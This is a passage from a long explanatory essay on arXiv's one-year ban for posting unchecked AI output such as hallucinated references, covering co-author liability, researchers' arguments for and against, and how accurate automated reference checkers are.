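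By these standards a year is long for a first offence that involves no lying. But the comparison is imperfect, because a suspended lawyer loses paid work and a banned researcher normally keeps a salary. Other bodies can also suspend a lawyer who has already been suspended by one. After the Ninth Circuit's decision, the US immigration appeals board suspended one of the two lawyers for a matching six months from practice before the board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*). arXiv doesn't publish the names of the people it bans, so other institutions are less likely to add penalties.

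Conferences and journals mostly act against the paper instead of the person. ACL rejected submissions to its 2026 conference that cited non-existent work, so their authors lost one paper and perhaps half a year. Grove reports that the British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers with suspected AI-generated references in May 2026. Their authors could submit something else the next day. arXiv could also just decline the paper, but posting there is so quick and easy that a declined author would lose little by trying again.

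### Names added without consent

arXiv typically holds all the authors of a paper responsible for it, so one person's pasted reference can get everyone banned. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich how arXiv could tell whether the authors had agreed to be on the paper. If a stranger wrote an AI-generated paper, added Kontorovich's name and uploaded it, would arXiv ban Kontorovich too?

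Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that joint responsibility applies only if everyone on the author list consented. He called adding a person without their knowledge "a major academic misconduct" and said arXiv would generally refer it to the institutions concerned. Kontorovich should therefore avoid the ban, provided arXiv finds out that the name was used without consent.

Such theft happens, at least in disreputable journals. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Times Higher Education, describes the case of Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg. Google Scholar notified Said of a new paper under Said's name. The topic was plausible, but Said had not written the paper, and it was plainly AI-generated. After a complaint, the paper stayed online under someone else's name, and two days later under a third. A related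 journal had published dozens of papers in the names of well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell. JMIR describes a similar scam in April 2026 that used the name of the cardiologist Eric Topol. Reese Richardson told the journal that predatory publishers borrow established scientists' identities "to confer legitimacy on themselves".

A stolen name might also help a paper pass arXiv's screening, since Sigurðsson has said that new authors get more attention. Well-known researchers are the most attractive targets, but they can also clear themselves most easily, because their colleagues would quickly notice an odd paper and a section chair would probably believe them. A little-known researcher might not learn about the paper until arXiv refused their next submission.

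Kontorovich also raised the reverse case, in which two people did write a bad paper together and one of them uploaded it. The other has an obvious reason to deny involvement. arXiv would have to look for emails or drafts that showed otherwise, and the uploader might be the only one who had them. Sigurðsson didn't explain how arXiv settles such a disagreement.

### Students and supervisors

A more common case is probably a student who adds a false reference to a paper that a supervisor signs without reading the bibliography. Both consented, so both are liable. The lawyers who filed the briefs in the Ninth Circuit case were in much the same position as the supervisor. They eventually admitted that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission and that they hadn't checked the citations themselves. The court penalised the lawyers. It seems fair to hold a supervisor to the same standard,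 since the supervisor has more experience than the student and takes credit for the paper.

The ban could affect many more people than those two. Dietterich didn't specify whether a banned researcher can co-author a paper that someone else uploads. If not, a supervisor with six students who each write two papers a year could have up to 12 papers kept off arXiv, ten of them by students who had nothing to do with the mistake. Those students would have to wait out the year or leave the supervisor's name off, which would be dishonest if the supervisor had contributed.

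The error can also come from the supervisor. The student may be the only person who notices it, and then has to tell somebody who controls their funding and recommendations that the bibliography is wrong. luispedro objects to penalising junior authors for things they can't control, and argues that responsibility should go to "those who have the power to change things". Minas Karamanis, in a comment on 4gravitons, predicted that a famous professor would get an email and a second chance, while a postdoc from a less-connected institution would get the year's ban. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but losing a year does more harm to a postdoc than to someone with tenure, who can wait.

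Courts sometimes penalize lawyers differently for the same document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. In Pennsylvania, a judge ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and a colleague only to share their firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). arXiv could, for example, give a one-year ban to the person who added the reference and a warning to the others. It would then have to find out who did what, which takes time, and the authors might disagree.

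### Collaborations of thousands

Some particle physics papers list thousands of authors. Pierre Colmez joked in a reply to Dietterich that the rule would be "a lot of fun" in such fields. Vitomir Kovanovic also objected to the rule's effect on large teams, in an article that ScienceAlert republished.

arXiv would not ban the whole list. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that it would defer to the collaboration, trusting it to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction. arXiv would inspect that person's later submissions closely and might ban them as well. This has some basis in experience. In several instances, Sigurðsson said, a member skipped the collaboration's internal review, or a complete outsider added the collaboration's name without telling it.

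The arrangement makes sense because a large collaboration has its own rules and committees, and knows better than arXiv who wrote which part. But Sigurðsson's examples concern papers that nobody cleared. If a collaboration reviewed a paper internally and still missed a hallucinated reference, all the authors would have consented to the paper. arXiv would presumably still defer to the group, since it would be unreasonable to ban 3,000 physicists over one citation.

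Teams of twenty or thirty have no such protection. luispedro describes life science papers that represent ten years or more of work, by authors who weren't all active at the same time. Such a team is too big for everyone to know the whole paper, but it usually has no committee that arXiv could defer to. Sigurðsson didn't say how many authors a paper needs to qualify for the exception.

### Asking co-authors to confirm

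Felipe Herrera, who welcomed the rule, suggested to Dietterich that arXiv have co-authors confirm their authorship. Machine Heart reports a more detailed version, in which a person's name would appear on the paper only after they had accepted an invitation and had a chance to review the manuscript.

On arXiv, the submitter could enter an email address for each co-author, and arXiv would send each of them a link to the finished PDF. The paper would go to the moderators once everyone had accepted. This would deal with both of Kontorovich's cases, since a stranger couldn't add Kontorovich's name unnoticed and a real co-author couldn't later deny having agreed. It would also show every author the final reference list at least once.

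The main drawback of requiring every co-author to confirm is delay. If each of five co-authors has a 90% chance of replying within two days, the chance that all five do is 59%. Someone would also have to decide how to handle co-authors who have died or moved on, and arXiv's support staff already have a backlog. A dishonest submitter could invent an email address for a famous co-author, so arXiv would need to link confirmations to accounts it had already verified.

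A less demanding option is to notify every co-author and let the paper go ahead unless somebody objects. This wouldn't delay honest teams, and victims of identity theft would hear about the paper at once. But silence is weak evidence of consent, so notification would do less to settle disputes after a ban. arXiv doesn't seem to have adopted either option.

### Whether co-authors will check each other's work

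Joint responsibility gives co-authors a reason to check. If arXiv banned only the person who added a hallucinated reference to a four-author paper, the other three would not risk a ban. Under joint responsibility, all four run the same risk, and any one of them can remove it for everyone by checking the bibliography.

When a paper has four authors, each may assume that another has checked it for AI errors. A small team can avoid this by giving one person the job, which is harder in a team of thirty where nobody is clearly in charge. Members of a small team also usually know each other and can read the whole manuscript in an afternoon. Joint responsibility should therefore work best in small teams, which is also where hallucinated references are most common.

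luispedro points out that in a large life science collaboration some authors can't judge everything in the paper even in principle, because the purpose of collaborating is to share expertise. That is a strong objection to making each author answer for every result. It is a weaker objection to this ban, because a statistician who can't assess the chemistry can still search for a title or notice a chatbot's offer to make changes. Dietterich's examples of proof are all things that a co-author could find without any knowledge of the subject.

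The authors who couldn't have known about the errors are those who never saw the final text. For example, a colleague may approve a draft on Monday, and the first author may add three references from a chatbot and upload the paper on Tuesday. The colleague could appeal and send arXiv the approved draft, and the Delaware judge spared a lawyer in a similar position. But the only condition Sigurðsson mentioned was consent to be an author, and the colleague did consent. Unless arXiv makes an exception, the colleague will be banned for a year.

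## Why researchers supported or opposed the rule

Researchers began arguing about the rule in the replies to Dietterich's thread on the day he posted it. Lucas Beyer, a machine learning researcher, wrote "Very good, please strongly enforce it", and Bruce Lambert called the rule "perfectly reasonable and defensible". A week later, *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026) called the critics both a "vocal minority" and "numerous researchers", but quoted only three of them.

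Nobody seems to have surveyed arXiv's authors, so it is unclear which side most of them take. Posts on X are a poor guide, partly because speaking up there can be unpleasant. Jim Miller, the economist who compared a hallucinated reference to a minor speeding offence, criticised the ban there and was then called a "fraud" and a "pathetic loser", according to Grove. One person promised to complain to his employer.

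### The case for making authors check

Dan Roy, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, defended the rule, arguing that it takes less work for authors to check their references than for all their readers to do it.

Checking every reference may not save time overall. On average, about one arXiv reference in 256 is hallucinated, so authors who spent two minutes on each reference would work eight and a half hours for every false one they found. If a false reference wastes ten minutes of a reader's time, more than fifty readers would have to look it up before checking saved more time than it took.

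But an author who has used a chatbot knows which references came from it and can check just those, while readers can't tell which ones to check. If the model invents one reference in ten, the author will find a false one in about twenty minutes, which is as long as two readers together would waste looking for it. False references also harm people who never open the paper. Zhao and colleagues warn that future language models may learn hallucinated references from the papers they train on. Roy's argument is therefore strong for the references that the rule is meant to catch, though a co-author who wasn't told about the chatbot has to check the whole list.

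The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons supports the rule, arguing that people shouldn't post a paper whose content they don't endorse. In some fields, checking citations takes almost no work. The physicist copied nearly every citation from INSPIRE, a database that updates automatically from arXiv and supplies references ready to paste.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, argued that people should be accountable for how they use it. Few of the critics dispute this. Even Minas Karamanis, who expects arXiv to treat famous professors more gently than postdocs, agrees that authors are responsible for their references and calls this "not a new principle". But arXiv could also hold authors accountable for an error by declining the paper or attaching a public correction, so someone can agree with Mollick and still think a year's ban is too long.

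Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner, supported the ban because it provides a way to enforce rules. "We have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms," she told Times Higher Education. She expects the ban to affect mainly paper mills, and has found that mills had offered many conference submissions for sale before the authors submitted them.

That expectation is harder to support. The rule punishes a failure to check, and a mill can run its bibliographies through a reference checker before delivering them. If it doesn't, the ban still falls on its customers rather than on the mill. It is also unclear how many offenders are mill customers. The newcomers and small teams most likely to cite hallucinated work could be buying papers or could be ordinary beginners.

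Brian Nosek suggested that a few people may produce much of the slop. If so, bans would be efficient. Zhao and colleagues' results don't rule this out, although they write that the results refute the "few bad apples" narrative. They counted how many bad references each paper had, not how many bad papers each person wrote. If 100 papers had one hallucinated reference each, the problem would look widespread even if five people had written 20 of those papers each.

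Two pieces of evidence lend some support to Nosek's view. From the years before 2023 to 2025, arXiv authors who cited hallucinated work increased their output almost twice as much as comparable authors did. Dietterich also blamed a fairly small proportion of authors for the moderators' workload in October. Neither shows how many hallucinated references come from the same people, but arXiv could find out by grouping the references by author.

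### Objections based on a misreading

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, pointed out that many critics had misread the rule. Several published objections support his point. Miller asked Dietterich whether every author now had to make sure that every citation was "real and accurate", and what would happen if one of the authors didn't know a source's language. Authors are responsible for accuracy, but an inaccurate citation isn't enough for a ban, and an author can check that a source exists without being able to read it.

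Eric Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, argued that good scholars shouldn't waste their talent on getting page numbers right, though a wrong page number isn't grounds for a ban. Daniel Tan thought the rule must be a joke, since arXiv itself uses AI to classify papers, and another commenter objected to a "quarantine of modern language tools". arXiv lets authors use AI, so neither of these two complaints applies to the rule.

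The critics misread the rule partly because early reports, such as 404 Media's, made it sound broader than it is.

Other critics understood the rule. Luca Ambrogioni accepted that false citations were serious, but pointed out that the penalty also covers copying mistakes, which Ambrogioni considers less harmful. Papers are long, and a stray chatbot remark could end up in the supplementary material of a good one. Dietterich's posts make no exception for this. Such a remark shows that nobody read that page, but it is much weaker evidence about the main results. In a complaint that ScienceAlert republished, Vitomir Kovanovic said that arXiv has no equivalent ban for discredited theories or illogical arguments.

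Researchers also disagreed about how easily an honest author could break the rule. 4gravitons thought it would be hard to do by accident without pasting text directly from a language model. Karamanis replied that many acquaintances no longer paste anything, because they have Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, write their papers directly. Such an agent can add a reference to the file without the author handling that line. Accidents will probably become more common as more people work this way, but that is also a reason for authors to read the finished paper, which is enough to find a leftover remark.

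### Posting papers somewhere else

Natalie Khalil objected that banned researchers would just post their papers on other sites, and that the cause of the problem would remain.

Some researchers already choose to post their papers elsewhere. On the day of Dietterich's announcement, Papailiopoulos (2026), a machine learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, described putting papers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The post doesn't mention the ban. Papailiopoulos liked that a paper on GitHub sits next to its code under a single link, goes online at once, and needs nobody's approval, and wondered what value arXiv offered by comparison.

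Papers are more permanent on arXiv than on GitHub, because arXiv keeps every public version with its date, while the owner of a GitHub repository can replace or delete a paper. arXiv also announces new papers to everyone who follows the subject. This matters more to a newcomer with no followers than to a well-known researcher who can send a link to thousands. Newcomers are also more likely to cite hallucinated work, so many of the people at risk of a ban would lose a lot by having to post elsewhere.

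Nobody outside arXiv can check whether banned authors move to other sites, because arXiv doesn't publish their names. The number of papers involved is probably small. If arXiv banned 1,000 people in a year and each posted three papers elsewhere, those 3,000 papers would equal a little over two days' submissions to arXiv at October's rate. The effect on a smaller server would be larger. SSRN received roughly 6,000 papers a month in the period that Zhao and colleagues studied, so if all the papers went there, the extra 250 a month would increase its intake by about 4%.

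Other sites are already under pressure. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Hahnel (2026) reports the same problem at Figshare, a repository for research papers and data. The Center for Open Science, which Nosek runs, warns that AI-generated content could overwhelm free services like its preprint site. SSRN's rate of hallucinated references in 2025 was almost five times arXiv's.

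The importance of Khalil's first objection depends on the purpose of the ban. If arXiv only wants to protect its moderators and readers, it benefits when a bad paper goes to GitHub instead. If it wants to keep false references out of the scientific literature, moving the papers elsewhere achieves very little, and could make things worse if the new site checks less.

### The causes that a ban leaves in place

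Khalil's second point is stronger, because a ban doesn't change how universities reward publication. Zhao and colleagues also argue that hallucinated references are a systemic problem, not just the fault of careless individuals. Achal Agrawal, who founded the research integrity group India Research Watch, told Grove that punishments are "always short-term and unsustainable solutions". Agrawal still considers them necessary until institutions stop "rewarding quantity". That seems right for arXiv, which can't change how universities promote staff but can make careless posting riskier.

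*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* blames the problem on conferences and journals that expect a detailed discussion of related work. It suggests that authors instead provide a record of an AI-assisted literature search, including the queries and the papers it found, and that conferences stop giving them extra pages for references. This would remove one reason to pad a bibliography, but it wouldn't help when an author has already made a claim and asks a chatbot for a source to support it.

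A post on the blog 4gravitons proposed that authors insert citations as links to real papers instead of typing them as text. The software would give an error if a link led nowhere, which would make most hallucinated references impossible. Unpublished manuscripts and private communications would need an exception, which careless authors could also use. In a comment on the post, Sylvain Ribault pointed out that Wikipedia already has a similar system, Cite Q, but that few editors use it because typing a reference is easier than creating a database entry for it. arXiv would probably have to make such a system compulsory.

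Miller expects better AI to solve the problem on its own, and predicted in June that hallucinated references "won't be a thing in a few years, even months". Until August 2025, however, they were becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about when language models were gaining the ability to search the web, and saw no sign of it levelling off. In 2026, ACL still found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. Miller may yet be right about newer models, but then the part of the rule that Miller objects to would do little harm, because arXiv would have hardly anyone to punish for hallucinated references.

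Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a machine learning researcher at New York University, would rather focus on senior researchers who upload dozens of papers a year. Hallucinated references are more common in papers by newcomers and small teams, so these senior researchers are probably not the main source.

Shwartz Ziv's argument is better as a point about responsibility. Someone who signs 36 papers a year, each with 40 references, is responsible for 1,440 references. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 48 hours, more than a working week. They can rely on co-authors to do it, but then their signature isn't evidence that they checked anything themselves.

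In theory, the ban puts prolific authors at greater risk. Suppose 8% of papers contain a hallucinated reference, and each of these has a 5% chance of getting its authors banned. Someone who posts 36 papers in a year would have a 13% chance of being banned that year, compared with less than 1% for someone who posts two. The real difference is probably smaller, because prolific researchers tend to work in larger teams, and it would disappear if arXiv were lenient with famous researchers.

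Whether anyone should publish that much is a separate dispute. Cutts (2026) argues against it in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. Prolific authors told Times Higher Education in November that there were explanations for their output. A researcher who runs a large laboratory may contribute something to every paper. Critics of high output would object to the number of papers even if none contained a false reference.

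### Whether arXiv should be a gatekeeper

Neal Amin, a former neuroscientist who founded a biotechnology company, wrote that the ban was "what overreaction looks like and how gatekeeping starts". But gatekeeping at arXiv started long before the ban. arXiv has long had moderators and required endorsements, and it declined papers well before ChatGPT. Another person who replied to Dietterich complained that arXiv had regularly rejected physics papers that reputable journals later published.

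arXiv's stated mission is to share papers "quickly and freely", but Reese Richardson thinks it is taking over part of the role of competitive journals and conferences in computer science and AI. Readers may then treat a paper's presence on arXiv as a sign of quality, even though no referee has approved it.

The one-year ban doesn't turn arXiv into a journal, because arXiv still doesn't vouch for a paper's results, which can be wrong even if every reference is correct. The peer-review-first requirement is a bigger change, because it requires a journal's approval before posting. But journals still do the reviewing, which is consistent with Singh's view, in the Data & Society essay about Ginsparg, that arXiv isn't the place to review a paper's argument.

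Avasthi is more hostile to this kind of filtering, and argues that even the strongest champions of open science are accidentally building journals because AI makes them nervous. Hahnel argues that a repository's inability to cope with the number of papers doesn't show that more publishing is bad. Hahnel sees no reason why someone who comes up with an interesting theory during a weekend with a chatbot shouldn't share it, even if it turns out to be wrong. Hahnel would make the status of each contribution visible, reward people who replicate and correct research, and let AI help authors check their work before they ask others to.

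Clear labels would help readers more than moderators, who would still have to look at theories written over a weekend unless arXiv stopped screening unreviewed papers. Labels also wouldn't make false references easier to spot. Most people in these fields already know that arXiv papers are preprints, yet having a paper there still confers status.

The astronomer Luigi Bedin would go further and split arXiv in two, according to the astronomy blog post *The Evolution of Preprints* (telescoper, 2026). One stream would contain papers with proof of acceptance by a journal, and the other drafts for discussion. His main complaints, which aren't about AI, are that astronomers have to keep track of several versions of the same paper and that authors can use an unreviewed draft to claim an idea first. With two streams, readers could ignore the drafts. This would apply a milder form of the peer-review-first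 requirement to everyone, since anybody could still post a draft but fewer people might read it.

These disagreements are about what arXiv is for, and better data on hallucinated references won't settle them. Avasthi and Hahnel care most about letting people share their work, while Bedin wants to save readers' time. telescoper's defence of early posting takes both into account. Authors who post before peer review expose their papers to extra scrutiny, which makes the final version more likely to be useful. But that only works if colleagues are willing to read drafts, and they will be less willing if they can't assume the authors have read them first.

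## Vitomir Kovanovic's case for checking by machine

Vitomir Kovanovic, an education researcher at Adelaide University, argued for using software to do some of the checking that authors neglect. He made the case on 18 May 2026, four days after Dietterich's announcement, in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. ScienceAlert republished the article.

Kovanovic doesn't object to AI writing as such. He cites an estimate that about one in eight biomedical papers now contains some, and thinks most researchers would agree that the real problem is the poor work AI makes easy to produce, as in the *Organization Science* study. He agrees that some sanction for reckless use of AI is a good idea, and grants that Dietterich's remark about not trusting anything in such a paper "may be true as far as it goes". But he finds a one-year ban for every author too drastic, arguing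 that it ignores how teams work and that arXiv doesn't punish other bad research in the same way. He would rather have AI check papers and people review whatever it flags.

### Trust within teams

Kovanovic writes that researchers used to work alone or in groups of two or three, so it was reasonable to expect each author to answer for the whole paper. Many papers now have four or five authors, and a few have hundreds, who each do their own part and trust the others to do theirs. Kovanovic thinks it's harsh to ban them all if one adds a hallucinated reference.

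For the largest groups, arXiv has since more or less accepted the objection, because it now leaves the main sanction to the collaboration. It still applies to a team of five or thirty, but it is hard to reconcile with Kovanovic's own proposal. If software can check a bibliography, any member of the team can run it on the final draft, whoever added the references. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of scanning one conference's papers at about four cents each. Teams will have less excuse for not using such tools as they get better and cheaper.

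### Why only AI errors?

Kovanovic points out that arXiv doesn't ban people for promoting discredited theories, using poor evidence or arguing illogically. Valeri Kremnev, who co-founded an AI startup in Berlin, fully supported the ban but asked "why only AI hallucinations, folks?", according to Nature. Dan Goldstein and Rex Douglass also asked why arXiv singles out AI errors.

arXiv can decline work from people who submit bad papers, or limit them to papers that journals have already published. But Kovanovic is right that a discredited theory doesn't bring its author a fixed one-year ban.

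The best defence of this difference is that a moderator can prove that a reference is false but has to judge whether an argument is bad. Russinovich and colleagues make a similar distinction: technical claims often need an expert's judgment, whereas a reference either leads to a real work by roughly the right authors or doesn't. Two physicists may disagree for years about whether a theory of gravity is discredited, and the one with the unpopular view may turn out to be right, but they can settle in minutes whether a journal printed an article on page 212. If arXiv banned people for bad arguments, moderators could punish colleagues for unpopular views.

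But proof of an error isn't enough to justify a ban. Suppose 20 patients rate a drug in whole numbers, and the paper reports a mean of 3.48. The mean of 20 whole numbers is a multiple of 0.05, so 3.48 must be wrong. Still, the author may have analysed the data carefully and then mistyped 3.45. A hallucinated reference is stronger evidence of carelessness, because it shows nobody looked up the source.

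This explains why arXiv punishes false references and not weak arguments, but not why the penalty applies only when a language model was involved. Deliberately making up a reference is worse than failing to check a chatbot's, and the proof that the cited work doesn't exist is the same in both cases. ACL rejects papers with non-existent references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". arXiv could use its general Code of Conduct to suspend an author who invents a reference, but Dietterich's posts set a fixed penalty only for unchecked AI output.

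The critics have the better argument on this point. ACL's wording also avoids a problem of proof because, as İlter points out, no one can tell from a false reference how it came about. An author could have assembled it from memory or imported it from a faulty database.

### How a reference checker works

Kovanovic writes that modern AI systems are "quite capable" of checking that every item in a reference list is a real paper available online. Several programs already do something like this. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one on AtomGPT, a website with AI tools for scientists.

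A language model first splits the reference into title, authors, journal and year. The program then searches Semantic Scholar for the most similar papers and scores each from 0 to 100 on three fields. The title and journal scores measure how similar the wording is, and the author score is the percentage of cited authors whose surnames appear on the real paper. The program combines them like this:

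score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The result depends on the paper with the highest score. If that score is at least 80, the reference counts as verified. A score from 60 to 79 counts as a partial match, and anything lower as probably hallucinated. The year doesn't affect the score.

A reference with a real title and the right journal but made-up authors scores 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, a partial match, so a person should look at it. But if the program fails to extract the authors' names, it uses the title score in place of the author score. The same reference then scores 100 and passes.

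Neralla and colleagues tried the program on the 100 hallucinated references that GPTZero had confirmed in NeurIPS papers. It classed 66 as probably hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and six as verified. The program usually detected the false references by their authors' names. Among the partial matches, the average title score was 94 and the average author score was 8, so a program that compared only titles would have accepted most of them.

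The researchers count the partial matches as detections, which gives a detection rate of 94%. But the test contained no real references, so a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100%, and the result doesn't show how often this program flags real ones by mistake.

### How accurate the checkers are

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests checkers on a mixture of real and false references. Its collection has 2,526 entries, of which 1,036 are real. The researchers made most of the false ones by altering real references, for example by swapping the authors or changing a word or two of the title.

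Language models checking references from memory gave very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the false references and wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5% of the real ones but missed more than half of the false ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the false ones but also flagged 70% of the real ones, so its warnings did little to distinguish between them.

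GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references when it could search databases, up from 84% when it couldn't, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though every database lacks some real papers.

The researchers then searched three databases with a simple program to see how much the decision rule mattered. When the program flagged references missing from at least one database, it flagged 73% of the real ones. When it flagged only references missing from all three, it flagged 5% of the real ones but caught only a quarter of the false ones, because many of those had real titles with other details changed.

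A database lookup can also fail. During the tests, Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key. A checker that treats such an error as proof that no record exists will wrongly flag authors whose references are fine. İlter's corrected audit avoids this by recording "not found" and "not checked" separately.

Recent papers are especially difficult. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were newer than its training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ran later, did about as well on these as on older papers. Newer models are now available and may do better, but arXiv authors often cite work from the past few months, which won't be in any model's training data.

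The best result came from using two programs in sequence. Kim and colleagues' software, bibtex-updater, compared each reference with databases and passed any it couldn't settle to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could search for more evidence. Together the programs caught 99% of the false references and flagged under 4% of the real ones. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit because they developed the software alongside the test.

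Real bibliographies are also messier than the database records used in the test. Badalova and Mayr tried checking tools on three real documents. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged more than a quarter of the good references and missed almost half of the bad ones.

GPTZero (2026), which sells a reference checker, says its own research helped motivate arXiv's ban. By the company's count, the tool flagged 90 of 300 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, and its staff confirmed a hallucinated reference in 50 of those 90, which makes the other 40 false alarms.

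Researchers outside the company tested the same tool in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It caught 1,809 of 2,500 false references that the researchers had generated and 338 of 467 from real manuscripts, or 72% of each. The researchers had built a competing system. They also counted references with a wrong year or journal as false, so some of the misses would not matter under arXiv's rule.

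### Checking a month of submissions

Suppose arXiv ran a checker on every reference in a month's submissions. The table assumes 42,000 papers, about as many as in October 2026, with 40 references each, or 1.68 million references in total. If 0.39% of them are hallucinated, as in 2025, about 6,550 are false. The table also assumes that a person needs five minutes to examine each flagged reference and that each checker performs as well as it did in its test.

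| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Hours to examine all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 6,300 | 800,000 | 0.8% | 67,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 6,000 | 269,000 | 2.2% | 23,000 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,500 | 62,000 | 9.5% | 5,700 |
| First pass of İlter's corrected audit | 2,500 | 8,200 | 24% | 890 |

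Even with the best combination from *HALLMARK*, arXiv's nearly 300 moderators would each have to spend 19 hours a month checking flags, nine in ten of which would be wrong. If the false alarms were spread at random, 78% of papers with perfect bibliographies would get at least one.

İlter's first pass needs far less work, about three hours per moderator. It flagged a reference only if no search found a similar title, or if the identifier led to a different work and the cited title couldn't be found. It relied on LaTeX files, which arXiv already has for many papers. But it caught only five of 13 fabricated references, and 13 is too few to estimate its detection rate reliably.

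Kovanovic's plan to have a person check the suspect references is therefore necessary, but it would be expensive if that person worked for arXiv, and authors could do it much more easily. The best combination would flag an average of 1.6 references per paper. An author could check these in about eight minutes, and probably less, since they may have the cited papers on file. arXiv could run the check at upload and ask the author to correct each flagged reference or show that it exists. So far, arXiv has only been testing screening tools.

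### Preventing false references

Authors could also avoid many errors by taking references from a database instead of having a language model write them. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for references to 931 real papers. The models received each paper's title and first author and could search the web. The researchers compared up to nine fields in each reference, such as the year, page numbers and identifier, with the correct record.

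The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of references were right in every field. For well-known papers, 92.7% of fields were correct, compared with 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of the errors were missing fields. The models made up 1.8% of all fields, and only 14 of the 2,793 references gave mostly another paper's details. So when a chatbot that can search makes a mistake in a reference to a real paper, the reference is usually incomplete or slightly wrong, which isn't grounds for arXiv's ban.

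The researchers then tried clibib, a small program that fetches a paper's record from databases without using a language model. Each model used the database record to correct its own reference. This raised the share of correct fields to 91.5% and the share of fully correct references to 78.3%, and it introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

Those gains are probably overstated. The researchers used clibib to build much of their answer key, so the test favoured it. The lookup also usually started from the paper's correct web address or identifier, which an author with a garbled reference may not have.

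Academic search tools take prevention further by citing only papers they have found. Tay explains that a tool can retrieve records from a database and give each a label, such as R1. A language model then writes an answer with these labels as citations. A rule-based program checks that every label belongs to a retrieved record. If one doesn't, the program sends the answer back to be rewritten. The model doesn't have to write references itself, so it has little opportunity to invent one.

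This fits Tay's small test of Consensus and Undermind, in which none of the 100 references was fabricated. But even a careful author who uses these tools should expect some false alarms from a checker. The checker in Tay's test flagged seven references, including one in which the title "Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen".

### Whether checking can replace the penalty

Kovanovic suggests using AI checks "rather than harsh sanctions", but conferences have used checkers to find papers to punish. ICLR (2026) ran one on its 19,525 submissions. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English, so at least three people reviewed every paper with a flagged reference. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let the authors appeal. ACL also had people confirm the software's findings before rejecting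 over 100 papers it had already accepted.

EMNLP, a conference on language technology, will use GPTZero's software to check every reference in every submission, according to GPTZero, and senior members of the programme committee will examine the references it flags. If they can't verify even one, the paper may be rejected and all its authors may be barred from submitting to the conference in 2026 and 2027. Machine checking here makes it easier to penalise the whole team, which is the opposite of what Kovanovic wanted.

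arXiv could combine checking and punishment more gently by warning authors first. Someone who had pasted in one bad reference would correct it and post the paper without a penalty. If an author insisted that a flagged reference was real and a moderator then proved that it wasn't, the author could hardly call it an oversight, and a ban would be much easier to justify. This would also answer most of Kovanovic's complaint about severity, since few careful teams would ignore a warning.

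Readers would get better bibliographies, but moderators would lose a useful sign of carelessness and find it harder to tell which papers nobody had read. In his interview with *Nature*, Dietterich asked what else authors leave unchecked if they skip something so simple. An author who had never read the paper could fix the flagged references in a few minutes and change nothing else. A paper mill could use arXiv's checker as a free proofreading service.

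That may still be a good trade-off for papers whose only fault is a stray reference. It would help less with the other evidence in Dietterich's posts, because a reference checker doesn't detect leftover chatbot remarks or notes about placeholder data.

### What a passed check leaves unexamined

A bibliography that passes an automated check may still contain fabricated references. İlter found nine that combined parts of real publications with invented details. Two of them had the correct arXiv identifier for the real paper, so a program that only tested whether the identifier worked would have accepted both. Comparing authors' names flagged only two of the nine. In five cases, the title was so different that the search did not find the real paper, so the program had no author list to compare.

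The databases can be wrong too. Tay warns that if Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex takes in fake papers, tools that rely on them will treat those papers as real. Someone has already uploaded a text to ResearchGate under the title of a hallucinated paper, so fake papers could get into a database without anyone hacking it.

A checker also can't tell whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. A model may take a claim from one paper and cite another, or cite the right paper but exaggerate its findings. Some newer tools try to catch this. Tay mentions SemanticCite, which checks each claim against the full text of the cited paper and classifies it as supported, partly supported, unsupported or uncertain. These classifications are again a matter of judgment, so they would be weak grounds for a ban, but they could be very helpful to an author before submission.

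Kovanovic would also have AI quickly check a paper's statistics, but he gives no figures on how well this works. Some of these checks are simple arithmetic. For example, a program could easily detect that whole-number ratings from 20 patients can't have a mean of 3.48. But it would find nothing wrong with a mean of 3.45, even if the author had invented the patients.

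## arXiv's other limits on submissions

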